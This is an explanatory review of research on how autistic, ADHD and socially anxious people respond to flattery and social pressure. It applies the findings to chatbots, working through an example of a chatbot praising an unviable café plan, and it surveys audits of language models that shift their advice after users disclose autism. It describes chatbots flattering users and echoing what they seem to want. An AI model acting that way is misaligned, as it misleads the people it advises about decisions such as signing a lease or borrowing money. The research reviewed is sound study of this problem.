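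Autistic players avoided the trap 61 per cent of the time and non-autistic players 63 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Autistic players took longer over the moves that avoided it. The researchers think these players may have reasoned deliberately about the computer's pattern of behaviour, much as people do when they compensate.

The game had explicit rules and no faces or voices to interpret, so it resembles a text chat more closely than a video clip does. But players found out at the end of each round whether the computer had misled them, whereas someone who believes a chatbot's praise of her café may not find out until she has signed a lease.

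### A chatbot praises a weak business plan

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge a chatbot's praise, so what follows is inference about how well the strategies would probably work.

Suppose the woman with the café plan shows it to a chatbot. The café would cost £600 a day to run and make £2 on each coffee, so it would have to sell 300 a day to break even. The village has 900 residents and few visitors. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant and says the café would fill a gap in the local market.

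Reading the tone is unlikely to help her. Her brother's voice is informative because he can't fully control it, so his doubts may show. A chatbot can write as enthusiastically about a bad plan as about a good one, and if it speaks, its synthetic voice can sound delighted about anything. Neurotypical users who are used to trusting warmth could be misled more than autistic users who have never relied on it. In the video study, autistic participants did worse only with speakers who gave themselves away, and a chatbot is more like the speakers who did not. Tone still has some use, though, because faint praise from a usually enthusiastic chatbot may be a warning.

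Asking about motive can also mislead her. If she wonders what the chatbot wants from her, the obvious answer is "nothing". An adviser with nothing to gain is usually more believable, so a question that works well with people leads her to trust the praise. A better question is what produced the reply, since training can reward agreement without anyone intending to deceive her. Being good at theory of mind gives her no obvious advantage here because, unlike in Michael and Brewer's crime scenarios, there may be no hidden intention to detect.

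She could ask the chatbot whether it really means the compliment. Her brother might look uncomfortable if she asked him, but the chatbot will produce another reply shaped by the same training. It may repeat the compliment or, if she sounds doubtful, say that the plan has serious problems after all. Either answer could be a response to what she seems to want. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy at explaining social blunders in short stories, but skill at explaining people doesn't make a chatbot's account of itself reliable.

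It makes sense to ask what the chatbot stands to lose. Her brother's offer of his savings was meaningful because he could lose a lot of money. The chatbot will lose nothing if the café fails, so its praise deserves less weight. But she might mistakenly trust the chatbot because it has no stake, as some autistic users do. Neurotypical users could easily do the same.

The chatbot's track record is easier to check than her brother's. She can give it a plan with an obvious flaw, as one Reddit user did, and see whether it objects. She can also start a new conversation with no stored memories, present her plan as a stranger's and ask whether to lend him money. If it approves of every plan, its approval of hers means little. A good record on other subjects could mislead her, because a chatbot that has answered her questions about tax forms accurately for months may still praise café plans far too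 much. The company may also have changed the model since she last tested it.

Reading a chatbot's praise literally can mislead, because "brilliant" then means that the plan is exceptionally good, which is false. It can also help, because someone who asks exactly what the chatbot has claimed will notice that "brilliant" is not a claim about how many coffees the café will sell. A reader who treats the word as politeness will discount it, but they learned how much to discount from people and may not discount a chatbot's praise enough. The remark about a gap in the market is more dangerous because it sounds like a fact, and nothing in its wording will make either kind of reader doubt it. Autistic people differ in how literally they read, so this is a comparison of strategies rather than of groups.

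Now suppose she has learned to distrust praise that comes before a request. This protects her from salespeople and from colleagues who want a favour. The chatbot asks for nothing, so the rule doesn't apply, and she may conclude that the praise is sincere. If the chatbot ends its reply by offering to write a letter to the bank, the offer might make her suspicious. But it would be the wrong reason for suspicion, since the chatbot could make the same offer after honest criticism.

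Participants in Livingston and colleagues' study described shallow strategies failing in this way in new contexts. Praise before a request is suspect because something other than the quality of her work may have caused it. A deeper version of her rule would include that reason, which also applies to the chatbot's praise. But if she replaces the old rule with "chatbots always flatter", she may throw away a good plan because a chatbot liked it.

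Checking the claim against evidence works best, because it doesn't depend on reading the speaker. To sell 300 coffees a day in a village of 900, she would need one resident in three to buy one every day. Anyone, autistic or not, can do that sum without knowing whether the claim was sincere, flattering or wrong. She can also count the customers at a café in a similar village, or ask its owner. If she asks the chatbot why the plan might fail, she should check those reasons too, because a chatbot asked to find problems may invent some.

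This takes more time and knowledge than looking at someone's face, and she has to remember to do it after hearing the answer she hoped for. It is also much harder when the question doesn't involve numbers. If she asks the chatbot whether she was right to quarrel with her brother over the café, she can't check the answer with a calculation, and some of the evidence is missing, including his side of the story.

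## Are neurodivergent people easier or harder to sway with praise and social pressure?

People tend to rely on what others think when a calculation can't settle a question, such as whether the woman with the café plan was right to quarrel with her brother. If autistic people care less about approval, they may be almost immune to flattery. Several experiments on autism and reputation seem to support this, but most tested how autistic people treat others rather than how praise affects them.

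### Giving flattery and being moved by it

*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) tested whether 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic boys, aged 12 to 15, would flatter an adult. Each boy rated ten drawings on a scale from 1 to 7. The experimenter then left, and a second one came in and asked him to rate two of the drawings again. When she came to one of them, she said, "Oh, that's my drawing!" The non-autistic boys raised their rating of her drawing by an average of 1.00 point, and the autistic boys by 0.11. Neither group's average rating of the other drawing changed much.

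The autistic boys differed widely from one another. Their ratings of the woman's drawing changed by anywhere from three points down to three points up, while no non-autistic boy lowered his rating or raised it by more than two points. At least one autistic boy therefore flattered her more than any non-autistic boy did. No autistic boy changed his rating of the other drawing by more than one point, so their ratings weren't just erratic. In both groups, boys who said they enjoyed social situations more tended to raise their ratings more, although the link was clear only among the autistic boys.

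This experiment measured how the boys flattered others. Nobody praised the boys themselves, so it can't show how praise affects them. Someone who would never call a colleague's dull talk brilliant may still be delighted to hear his own called brilliant. He might even be easier to flatter if he assumes that other people also praise only what they like.

Research on donations has the same limitation. Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, asked adults to make real donations to charity, sometimes with an observer present. Non-autistic people gave more when someone was watching, but autistic people did not. Both groups did better on a concentration task when watched, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer. The researchers concluded that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them.

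A later experiment makes that conclusion look too strong, because its autistic participants could evidently think about their reputation when they had a reason to. Cage, Pellicano and colleagues (2013), in *Reputation management*, repeated the test with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults and again found that being watched did not make autistic people give more to charity. But some participants could also give money to the observer, and knew that the observer could later give money to them. In that situation both groups gave the observer more when watched, though the effect was weaker among autistic people.

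Autistic adults also like to present themselves well. In *Autistic People Do Enhance Their Selves* (2019), 130 autistic and 130 non-autistic people marked statements about themselves as true or false. The statements came from a type of questionnaire that detects whether people describe themselves in a socially desirable way. Participants then read what the statements measured and answered again. Both groups claimed more of the desirable qualities before they knew the purpose than afterwards, and the groups did not differ significantly at either point. This is more relevant to flattery than donating is, because people who want to think well of themselves have a reason to welcome praise. But it doesn't show how much praise would change their minds.

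### Praise from peers

In an experiment reported in *Peers influence prosocial behaviour in adolescent males with autism spectrum disorders* (Van Hoorn and colleagues), 144 boys aged 11 to 17, some autistic and some not, played a game in which each player divided tokens between himself and his group. Virtual spectators praised boys for giving more to the group in one condition and for giving less in another. The autistic and non-autistic boys followed the praise to a similar extent, according to *Autistic traits, adolescence, and anti-social peer pressure* (Verrier, Halton and Robinson, 2020).

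Boys with more autistic traits responded less to the feedback that encouraged selfishness. They may have held more firmly to the rule that sharing is good, or noticed that everyone earned more if the whole group shared. Either habit could help when a chatbot tells someone he was right to behave badly. But this finding is based on trait scores, and comparing diagnosed with undiagnosed boys did not show the same effect.

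The praise both made the boys feel good and told them what their peers wanted, so a boy could have followed it because he enjoyed it or because he took it as an instruction. A chatbot's compliment often contains no instruction, so this result is the nearest available evidence but not a close match. It does count against complete immunity to praise.

### When everyone else gives the wrong answer

Psychologists have studied social pressure far more than praise. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to judge which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when participants were paid for correct answers.

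Franzen and Mader also tested whether people with a greater need for social approval conformed more, and found no convincing link. So even if autistic people do care less about approval on average, other people's opinions may not influence them any less.

In one small study, autistic children went along with a false majority much less often than other children did. *Social conformity and autism spectrum disorder* (Yafai, Verrier and Reidy, 2013) compared 15 autistic children with 15 others, whose average age was nine. The researchers replaced the lines in Asch's conformity test with pictures of long, thin things such as giraffes and carrots. The experimenter told each child which picture "most people" thought was the right match, instead of using a group of actors, and on 12 of the 18 trials this was false. The non-autistic children followed the false answer 4.67 times on average and the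 autistic children 0.80 times. The gap remained when the researchers left out the children who had realised that the experimenter was trying to mislead them.

That difference is so large that 15 children per group is enough to detect it. But the children could find the correct answer by looking carefully at the giraffes on the screen. A person asking a chatbot about a quarrel has no comparable way to check the answer.

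The evidence on adults begins with a 1994 experiment in which Dermot Bowler and a colleague named Worley ran Asch's conformity test on adults with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that clinicians now include within autism. Later papers give conflicting accounts of the result. Yafai and colleagues, and later Verrier and colleagues, report that these adults conformed less than the comparison groups, while Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues report in *Social Conformity in Autism* (2018) that the rates were similar. Bowler explains in a 2012 paper with Maras, *Suggestibility, compliance and psychological traits in high-functioning adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, that the autistic group conformed less, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because the sample was so small.

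*Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* (Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. All 17 comparison participants conformed to the group at least once, but only four of the eight autistic participants did. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments, so the non-significant result presumably concerns how often people conformed rather than whether they ever did. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and neither "conformed less" nor "conformed equally" is a fair summary without the sample size.

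In their own experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues distinguished two reasons for following others: wanting to fit in (normative influence) and wanting to be right, which leads people to treat others' answers as evidence (informational influence). They preregistered the prediction that autistic adults would be less affected than non-autistic adults by the wish to fit in, but equally affected by the wish to be right. They tested 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults in Japan.

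One task tested the wish to fit in. Participants rated how much they liked 100 T-shirt designs, saw a made-up average rating from other people after each one, and later rated the designs again. Another task tested the wish to be right. Participants saw pictures of 41 to 90 dots for half a second each, estimated the number, saw what they believed was other people's average estimate, and could then revise their own. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

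The results were the opposite of the prediction. Both groups' opinions of the T-shirts moved towards other people's by about the same small amount. In the dot task, autistic participants' estimates moved about a third less than non-autistic participants' estimates. This cost them money, because their first guesses were less accurate on average and the other estimates would have helped.

Much of the difference came from nine autistic participants who never changed an answer in 100 trials. Only one non-autistic participant did the same. When the researchers removed the nine, the groups no longer differed. This is limited evidence, because removing the least responsive third of one group will always raise its average. Still, the autistic participants seemed to divide into those who ignored the other estimates and those who used them much as the non-autistic participants did. The nine had no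 more autistic traits than the other autistic participants and were no more fixed in their opinions of T-shirts.

The researchers suggest that autistic participants may have changed their T-shirt ratings out of a habit of masking, while privately keeping their original opinions. The experiment did not test this. The explanation is also a little strained, because the masking would have had to be automatic. Participants did not know they would rate the designs again, and they could hardly have remembered the average rating for each of 100 shirts.

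A study of teenagers by Verrier and colleagues complicates the obvious explanation that age accounts for the difference between the children and the adults. They asked 132 pupils aged 12 to 16, about half of them autistic, what they would do if friends wanted them to smoke or skip school. After the researchers accounted for autistic traits and other factors such as age and gender, an autism diagnosis made no significant difference to how often pupils said they would go along, but pupils with more autistic traits said they would do so less often. As in the token game, it would have been misleading to report the result about traits as a result about autistic people.

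### False answers from people and from computers

Lazzaro and colleagues came closest to testing the influence of AI, because some of the false answers in their study supposedly came from computers. They studied 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. Participants sat in groups of five that included actors and watched 125 words appear on a screen. Then they went to separate cubicles and saw 240 words one at a time, half of them new. For each word, they said whether they had seen it before and how confident they were.

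After a break, participants took the test again, but they usually saw four other answers to each question before giving their own. These answers supposedly came from the rest of their group in one half of the test, and from four computer programs in the other. The researchers said that the programs searched a database of words using an algorithm about as accurate as an average person. They asked participants to answer from their own memory.

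The important trials were the 40 in each half where the participant had been right the first time, though usually not completely certain, and then saw four wrong answers. The researchers also included some trials with no answers shown, to see how often people got a word wrong because they had forgotten it. The table shows how often participants got a question wrong after first getting it right.

| What participants saw | Autistic | Non-autistic |
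|---|---|---|
| Four wrong answers from people | 66.3% | 58.9% |
| No answers, in the same half | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| Four wrong answers from computers | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| No answers, in the same half | 31.4% | 23.6% |

The autistic group's higher error rates mostly reflect slightly more forgetting, and the difference in forgetting was not significant. With forgetting subtracted, false answers from people raised the error rate by 36 percentage points among autistic participants and 35 among the others. False answers from computers raised it by 19 and 21 points, respectively. Both groups followed people more than computers, even though the researchers had described the two as equally accurate.

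Participants then learned that all the answers had been random, and took the test a third time. In the trials where people had misled them, autistic participants still gave the wrong answer 28.1 per cent of the time and non-autistic participants 27.0 per cent, which was more than forgetting could explain. In both groups, the errors that computers had caused were harder to tell apart from ordinary forgetting, so the computers' influence may have largely worn off once participants knew the answers were random. This would be encouraging if it applied to chatbots, but these participants were correcting their memory of a word, whereas Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed a computer's praise even though they knew it meant nothing.

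With 22 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The data favour equal conformity over a difference by a factor of about three, which is modest support. The autistic group was far more socially anxious, but adjusting for anxiety did not change the result.

The researchers excluded eight non-autistic participants whose answers afterwards suggested they had guessed that the responses were fake, but no autistic participants for that reason. If the eight had resisted the false answers because they guessed this, excluding them made the non-autistic group look easier to sway than it was.

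The imbalance might mean autistic participants were less likely to suspect a trick, which would matter for flattery. But it could also reflect recruitment, because the non-autistic participants came from a university volunteer pool, and people who often take part in psychology experiments learn to expect deception. The gap was much smaller in the children's study, where four autistic children and seven non-autistic children had realised what the experimenter was doing. The autistic adults in Michael and Brewer's crime scenarios were at least as suspicious as everyone else.

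The computer programs in this study were not much like chatbots. They gave one-word answers with no explanation, and participants knew almost nothing about them. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years might trust it more than they would trust four strangers. How people rank humans and machines depends on the machine and the question, as with the autistic workers who preferred GPT-4's advice to a graduate student's.

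*Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* also found that other people's preferences influenced autistic and neurotypical adults equally. It examined whether people's willingness to wait for a larger reward shifts towards someone else's. The researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether any difference between two groups is smaller than a limit set in advance. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. None of the AQ subscales predicted the size of the shift in the neurotypical participants.

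### Leading questions and unreasonable requests

Forensic psychologists want to know whether autistic people are more likely to give false evidence under pressure. They distinguish suggestibility (coming to believe what someone else says) from compliance (going along with it while privately disagreeing). Flattery could work through either. One person might believe a chatbot's claim that her café plan is brilliant, while another might let the chatbot draft a letter to the bank because that seems easier than refusing.

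Maras and Bowler tested both in a study of 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults, not all of whom completed every task. Participants heard a short story and answered 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. One misleading question was whether a couple in the story had a dog or a cat, when they had neither. The experimenter then told every participant that they had made several errors and must answer again more accurately. The two groups accepted a similar number of false suggestions and changed a similar number of answers after the criticism.

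Maras and Bowler describe an earlier study by North and colleagues that found the same with 26 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults. In another experiment, Maras and Bowler showed people slides of a bank robbery, then a newspaper report with false details. Autistic and non-autistic witnesses were equally likely to include those details in their own accounts.

The criticism matters because a strong reaction to it can look like susceptibility to praise, as in Cheng's experiments. In these two studies, autistic people showed no sign of giving way more readily when criticised, though being told you misremembered a story is much milder than being told you treated your sister badly.

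The results on compliance are less reassuring. North's autistic participants were more likely than others to agree with statements such as "I give in easily when I am pressured". Maras and Bowler used the same questionnaire and found no significant difference. In *Compliance in autism* (2019), Chandler, Russell and Maras compared 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults and again found higher scores in the autistic group. People with lower self-esteem described themselves as more compliant, and the autistic group had lower self-esteem, more anxiety and more experience of bullying.

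Chandler and colleagues also tested behavior, using the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone makes an unreasonably large request and, if it is refused, a smaller one. The autistic group was more compliant overall. According to Verrier and colleagues, autistic participants were much more likely to agree to the large request, but there was also some evidence that non-autistic participants were more likely to agree to the smaller one, and that autistic participants more often refused both.

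People's self-reported compliance did not predict their behaviour, so the questionnaire is a poor basis for predicting how someone will respond to a chatbot's suggestion. The behaviour is more informative, but participants were responding to a person, not a chatbot. Someone who gives in to avoid confrontation has less reason to do so with a chatbot, and autistic users have said they like chatbots because they can speak bluntly to them.

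### ADHD, quick rewards and rejection

Two features associated with ADHD might make flattery more powerful. One is a preference for immediate rewards, such as a chatbot's praise. Psychologists usually study this preference with money, for example by asking whether someone would rather have £10 today or £15 next month.

This preference predicts what people will choose better than what they will believe. A man with ADHD who enjoys quick praise might open the chatbot more often, or turn to it instead of starting his tax return, but he won't necessarily think more highly of his business plan. The praise might even affect his opinion less than it would other people's, if he moves on before absorbing it. An experiment that measured only beliefs could therefore find no difference between people with and without ADHD, and miss a large difference in how much they used the flattering chatbot.

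The other feature is sensitivity to rejection. The "rejection-sensitive dysphoria" that a poster in an ADHD community mentioned is not an official diagnosis. Distress over rejection is not among the diagnostic criteria for ADHD, and many people without ADHD experience it too.

People who are hurt more than most by criticism would probably avoid chatbots that criticise them. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones. People with ADHD might choose it even more often, and would then receive more flattery even if each compliment affected them no more than it affected anyone else. No known chatbot experiment has compared people with ADHD to others on any of this, so these predictions are guesses based on symptoms and a few forum posts.

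### Social anxiety and trust in chatbots

Social anxiety could explain some differences that look like effects of autism. People who fear judgement have a reason to like a chatbot that never seems to judge them, whether or not they are autistic.

*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 adults about using chatbots to cope with social anxiety. Of the 65 people without significant symptoms, 16 said they would not be interested, compared with 3 of the 41 whose symptoms were severe or very severe. After accounting for previous use of chatbots, people with severe or very severe symptoms had roughly three times the odds of being more willing than people without significant symptoms. Mild and moderate symptoms made no significant difference.

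The researchers also interviewed 17 of the participants. Those with severe symptoms valued support without judgement and the chatbot's apparent understanding of their feelings, while those with milder symptoms cared more about its reliability and accuracy. This is concerning because a flattering chatbot can seem especially understanding without being any more accurate. However, 80 per cent of the people surveyed had not used a chatbot for social anxiety in the previous six months, so most were predicting what they would do. The advertisements also invited people interested in the idea, which probably made chatbots look more popular than they are.

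Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, measured trust directly in 501 students in southwest China. Students with more social anxiety trusted chatbots slightly more. The correlation was 0.22, so if you picked two of these students at random, the more anxious one would also be the more trusting about 57 times in 100.

The researchers concluded that anxious students place more trust in chatbots largely because they see them as more intelligent. Perceived intelligence statistically accounted for 69 per cent of the link between anxiety and trust, but it correlated with trust at 0.80, so the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same attitude. Anxious students rated chatbots as more intelligent only if they attributed few human traits to them, so they may be impressed by a chatbot's competence rather than its warmth.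 This also fits the Italian study of ChatGPT users, in which socially anxious people were no more attached to ChatGPT than anyone else.

Neither study exposed participants to flattery. People can trust a chatbot more in general without being more impressed by its compliments, especially if they usually doubt compliments. Relying on chatbots may also make people more anxious around others, rather than anxiety leading them to trust chatbots.

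### From social pressure to a flattering chatbot

Each of these findings suggests something different about how neurodivergent people would respond to a flattering chatbot. The table gives the most natural prediction from each finding and the main reason to doubt it.

| Finding | Prediction for a flattering chatbot | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic boys flattered an artist less on average (Chevallier and colleagues) | None | Nobody flattered the boys |
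| Peers' praise swayed autistic and non-autistic boys alike (Van Hoorn and colleagues) | Equal effect | The praise also showed what peers wanted |
| Autistic children rarely followed a false majority (Yafai and colleagues) | Weaker effect in children | They could see the right answer |
| Autistic and non-autistic adults followed false answers equally, and people more than computers (Lazzaro and colleagues) | Equal effect, weaker than from people | The programs explained nothing and praised nobody |
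| Nine of 30 autistic adults ignored other estimates (Kobayashi and colleagues) | No effect on a minority | They had just committed to an answer about dots |
| Autistic adults agreed more readily to a large request (Chandler and colleagues) | More willingness to act on a chatbot's suggestions | A person was asking |
| Socially anxious students trusted chatbots slightly more (Li and colleagues) | Slightly stronger effect | Trust in general may not extend to praise |

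The best guess is that autistic adults are swayed as much as other adults, because that is what the studies most similar to being flattered by a chatbot suggest. But this guess is about averages, and autistic participants repeatedly varied more than the others did. Some boys raised their rating of the artist's drawing by three points while others lowered it by as much, and some adults ignored every estimate of the dots while others used them. A chatbot's flattery could affect some autistic people a great deal and others hardly at all, even if its average effect were the same as in other people.

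There is also a more basic problem. In the experiments on conformity, other people contradicted the participant, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with its user. A simple formula shows when the results might still apply. Suppose that someone who hears another opinion moves part of the way towards it:

new opinion = own opinion + w × (chatbot's opinion − own opinion)

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the chatbot and 1 for someone who adopts its opinion completely. If a woman gives her café plan 6 out of 10, the chatbot gives it 9 and w is 0.5, her rating rises to 7.5. If she had already given it 9, the chatbot's praise would not change her rating, though it might make her more certain of it. Research on conformity is therefore relevant to praise that exceeds what people already think of themselves, but has little relevance to a chatbot that repeats what they already believe.

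By the same formula, the same praise could affect two people differently even if they give it equal weight. A woman who rates her own plan 4 would end up at 6.5, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 1.5. The autistic adults in Chandler's study had lower self-esteem than the non-autistic adults, although Maras and Bowler found no significant difference in theirs. People who underrate their own work may therefore raise their rating more when a chatbot praises it, and part of that rise would make the rating more accurate. But they may also find high praise implausible and give it less weight.

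People like the nine who never revised their estimates have a weight close to 0, at least when they have just given an answer. Neither flattery nor honest criticism from a chatbot would change their opinion of a bad plan. If one of them had already decided to open the café, a chatbot that did the sum about 300 coffees a day might make no more difference than one that called the plan brilliant.

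## Do chatbots treat users who disclose autism differently?

A chatbot might give different answers to users who mention being autistic. Autistic and non-autistic people could then reach different conclusions even if they give its opinion the same weight. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) notes that people often disclose a disability to get something they need rather than to express an identity. An autistic user who discloses usually hopes for more suitable advice. The chatbot might provide it, or it might rely on stereotypes, talk down to the user or agree with them more.

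In the largest test of this question, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Caleb Wohn and five colleagues measured how often six language models changed their advice about everyday dilemmas when the user disclosed autism. They then asked autistic people what they thought of the changes.

### Turning stereotypes into dilemmas

The researchers collected 12 common stereotypes about autistic people from earlier work, such as that they are introverted, obsessive, honest or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the introversion dilemma, a tired person whose colleagues have invited them out for drinks asks whether to decline and rest or go along and bond with the team.

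Six models then each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, which made 120 scenarios per stereotype. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. They then answered all the scenarios, choosing one option and giving a reason each time.

Before testing disclosure, the researchers checked that the dilemmas were relevant to the stereotypes. They told the models that the user had the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, or its opposite, and compared the advice. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The dilemmas about meanness produced a difference in only two of the six models, the fewest for any stereotype.

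The researchers then compared answers to users who said they were autistic, in one of five wordings, with answers to users who said nothing about themselves. Each model answered each scenario ten times under all four conditions, giving about 345,000 responses. For each model and stereotype, the researchers calculated a disclosure gap:

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| / the larger of the two

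Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the social invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3 per cent) when the user disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5 per cent) when the user did not. The model therefore gave this advice 79 per cent less often to users who did not disclose autism.

The size of the gap depends on which option you count. If you count the answers that advised going, the same change in Claude's advice gives a gap of 0.70. Plain percentages are easier to interpret, because a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would give a gap of 0.50 even though it would change the advice for only one user in a hundred.

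### Which advice changed

The table adds up the six models' answers for half of the stereotypes, using the counts that Wohn's team published.

| Advice | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | 6 |
| Stick with a favourite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% | 6 |
| Stay at home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 5 |
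| Let an offence go instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% | 5 |
| Push for an unusual idea that the group doubts | 63% | 66% | 3 |
| Give up on a hard intellectual problem | 59% | 60% | 0 |

Disclosing autism made a significant difference to the models' advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The advice shifted most towards staying in and sticking with the familiar. The models did not treat autistic users as less intelligent, judging by how often they advised giving up on hard problems. Disclosure also had little effect on whether models advised telling a friend an unwelcome truth or pointing out a colleague's mistake.

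Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because the statistical tests treated the 1,200 answers in each condition as independent when they came from only 120 scenarios. The study also didn't test an irrelevant disclosure, such as "I am left-handed", for comparison. Mentioning a fact about yourself while asking for advice implies that it matters, so any personal statement might have produced some of the change. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 35 to 74 per cent.

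Stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. If models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted", disclosing autism should change the advice most in the same scenarios where calling oneself introverted did. The researchers calculated this correlation for each of 12 stereotypes, and the average ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, each scenario had only ten answers per condition, and the resulting noise would weaken the correlation even if stereotypes explained the whole pattern.

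The counts give another reason to doubt that the models simply treated autistic users as introverts. The models advised autistic users to decline the invitation 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for users who called themselves introverted, shy or something similar. In the dilemmas about confrontation, which were meant to test the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, Llama and DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to "dangerous" users and less often to autistic users. A general association between autism and stress might explain the advice better than any one stereotype, but the audit did not test this.

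### Protective or patronising

The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, who all reported a formal diagnosis. The interviewer was also autistic. Participants saw charts showing how disclosure had changed the models' choices, each with one model's explanation of its choice. They also compared pairs of ordinary written replies, one to a user who had disclosed autism and one to a user who had not.

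Some participants found the cautious advice affirming. One woman appreciated it because she did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Others found it infantilising. A man described such advice as "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you", and a woman was furious at a reply that discouraged the user from asking someone out. Another man thought the same reply made some sense. One participant found a reply so cold that it seemed meant for Spock, the unemotional science officer in *Star Trek*, and the study takes its title from that reaction.

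These disagreements make it hard to call the change in advice simply a bias. Someone who finds parties exhausting may be glad to be told they can stay home, while someone who is lonely may need encouragement to go. The only information the models had about the user was that they were autistic, which isn't enough to tell which of these people was asking. Most participants said they would still disclose autism when asking for advice about other people. One suggested asking the same question with and without disclosure and comparing the answers.

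Several participants judged the advice more kindly after reading a model's explanation. Many had assumed from the charts that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending. One woman changed her mind after reading an explanation about the autistic person's comfort, and said she had "jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality".

But her first conclusion may have been right. Each model had to give its decision before its reason, so the reason justified a choice the model had already written down. Even a sensible reason might not show that the model would have chosen differently if the user had left out one sentence. That was visible only in the charts, which people who use chatbots at home don't see.

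A plausible reason can therefore make people more comfortable with advice without making the advice any better. It could also make flattery more convincing. A user might dismiss "You were right to leave early" as politeness, but would be less likely to if three sentences about sensory overload followed it. The interviews can't show how strong this effect is, because the researchers picked the examples and did not measure opinions before and after each explanation. They also interviewed only autistic people, and non-autistic people may find such explanations just as persuasive.

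### Autistic characters in a simulation

How a model writes about autistic people may help explain why its advice to them changes. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini play all four members of a group of college students who had to finish an assignment by five o'clock. In each simulation, the description of one student included the word "autistic". Each student was the autistic one in 30 simulations, for a total of 120.

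The researchers questioned both characters after each conversation. The non-autistic characters reported difficulties 58 per cent of the time with an autistic partner and 43 per cent of the time with a non-autistic one. They said they had treated the autistic character differently because of autism 77 per cent of the time. But the autistic characters, on average, rated how differently others had treated them at only 2.2 out of 10, and how well others had treated them at 9.2.

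In their answers, the non-autistic characters were patient, checked on the autistic character's progress and broke ideas into manageable pieces. The autistic characters struggled with unspoken cues, became overwhelmed and were grateful for help. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent on others. They contrast this with Milton's double empathy problem, in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other.

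The questions probably contributed to this portrayal, because they asked directly whether a character had treated someone differently for being autistic, which invites a story about accommodation. The researchers also tested only one model, and how it writes fictional students may not predict how it answers real ones. Still, a model that tends to portray autistic people as easily overwhelmed might well advise an autistic user to skip a party.

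### Newer models and other diagnoses

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. No known study has repeated the audit of social advice on the latest models, but two other studies from 2026 tested somewhat newer ones and included ADHD and dyslexia.

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, put 24 questions to GPT-5's chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model either no information about the user, a profile of a neurodivergent user, or a profile with instructions on how to adapt. The four profiles described users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Two language models scored the 576 answers.

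In some of the questions, users wanted help with masking. In one, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. The profile alone barely changed how much the answers encouraged masking. On a scale from 0 to 4, Claude's average went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. With instructions not to recommend masking, both scores fell by more than a third.

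The profile did change the style of the answers. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about 2 per answer to under 0.5. The answers also scored higher for quality of validation, although their tone became less cheerful. Good validation is not necessarily flattery, but if a model flatters someone, the flattery will sound more certain with fewer of these words.

The answers rarely seemed patronising, but the two scoring models' scores for this differed so much that the result means little. The profiles also included preferences about format and tone, so the study doesn't show how chatbots would respond to "I have ADHD" alone. It also doesn't show whether disclosing ADHD and disclosing autism have different effects, because the main analysis combined the four profiles.

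In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested bare statements, including "I am autistic", "I have ADHD" and "I have dyslexia". They asked five models, all free to download and run, 500 difficult questions from fields such as physics, law and medicine. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after 26 different disclosures of disability, some made in an earlier message about another task. They report that disclosure made the answers less technical, especially in physics and mathematics.

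Their main score can't establish this on its own. It measures how much of the ordinary answer's technical content is missing from the answer given after disclosure, and it can't fall below zero. Two answers to the same question always differ somewhat, so the average would be above zero even if disclosure had no effect. The researchers did not compare pairs of ordinary answers to measure this baseline. A standard measure of reading level is better evidence because it can move in either direction. It fell by about 0.9 of an American school grade.

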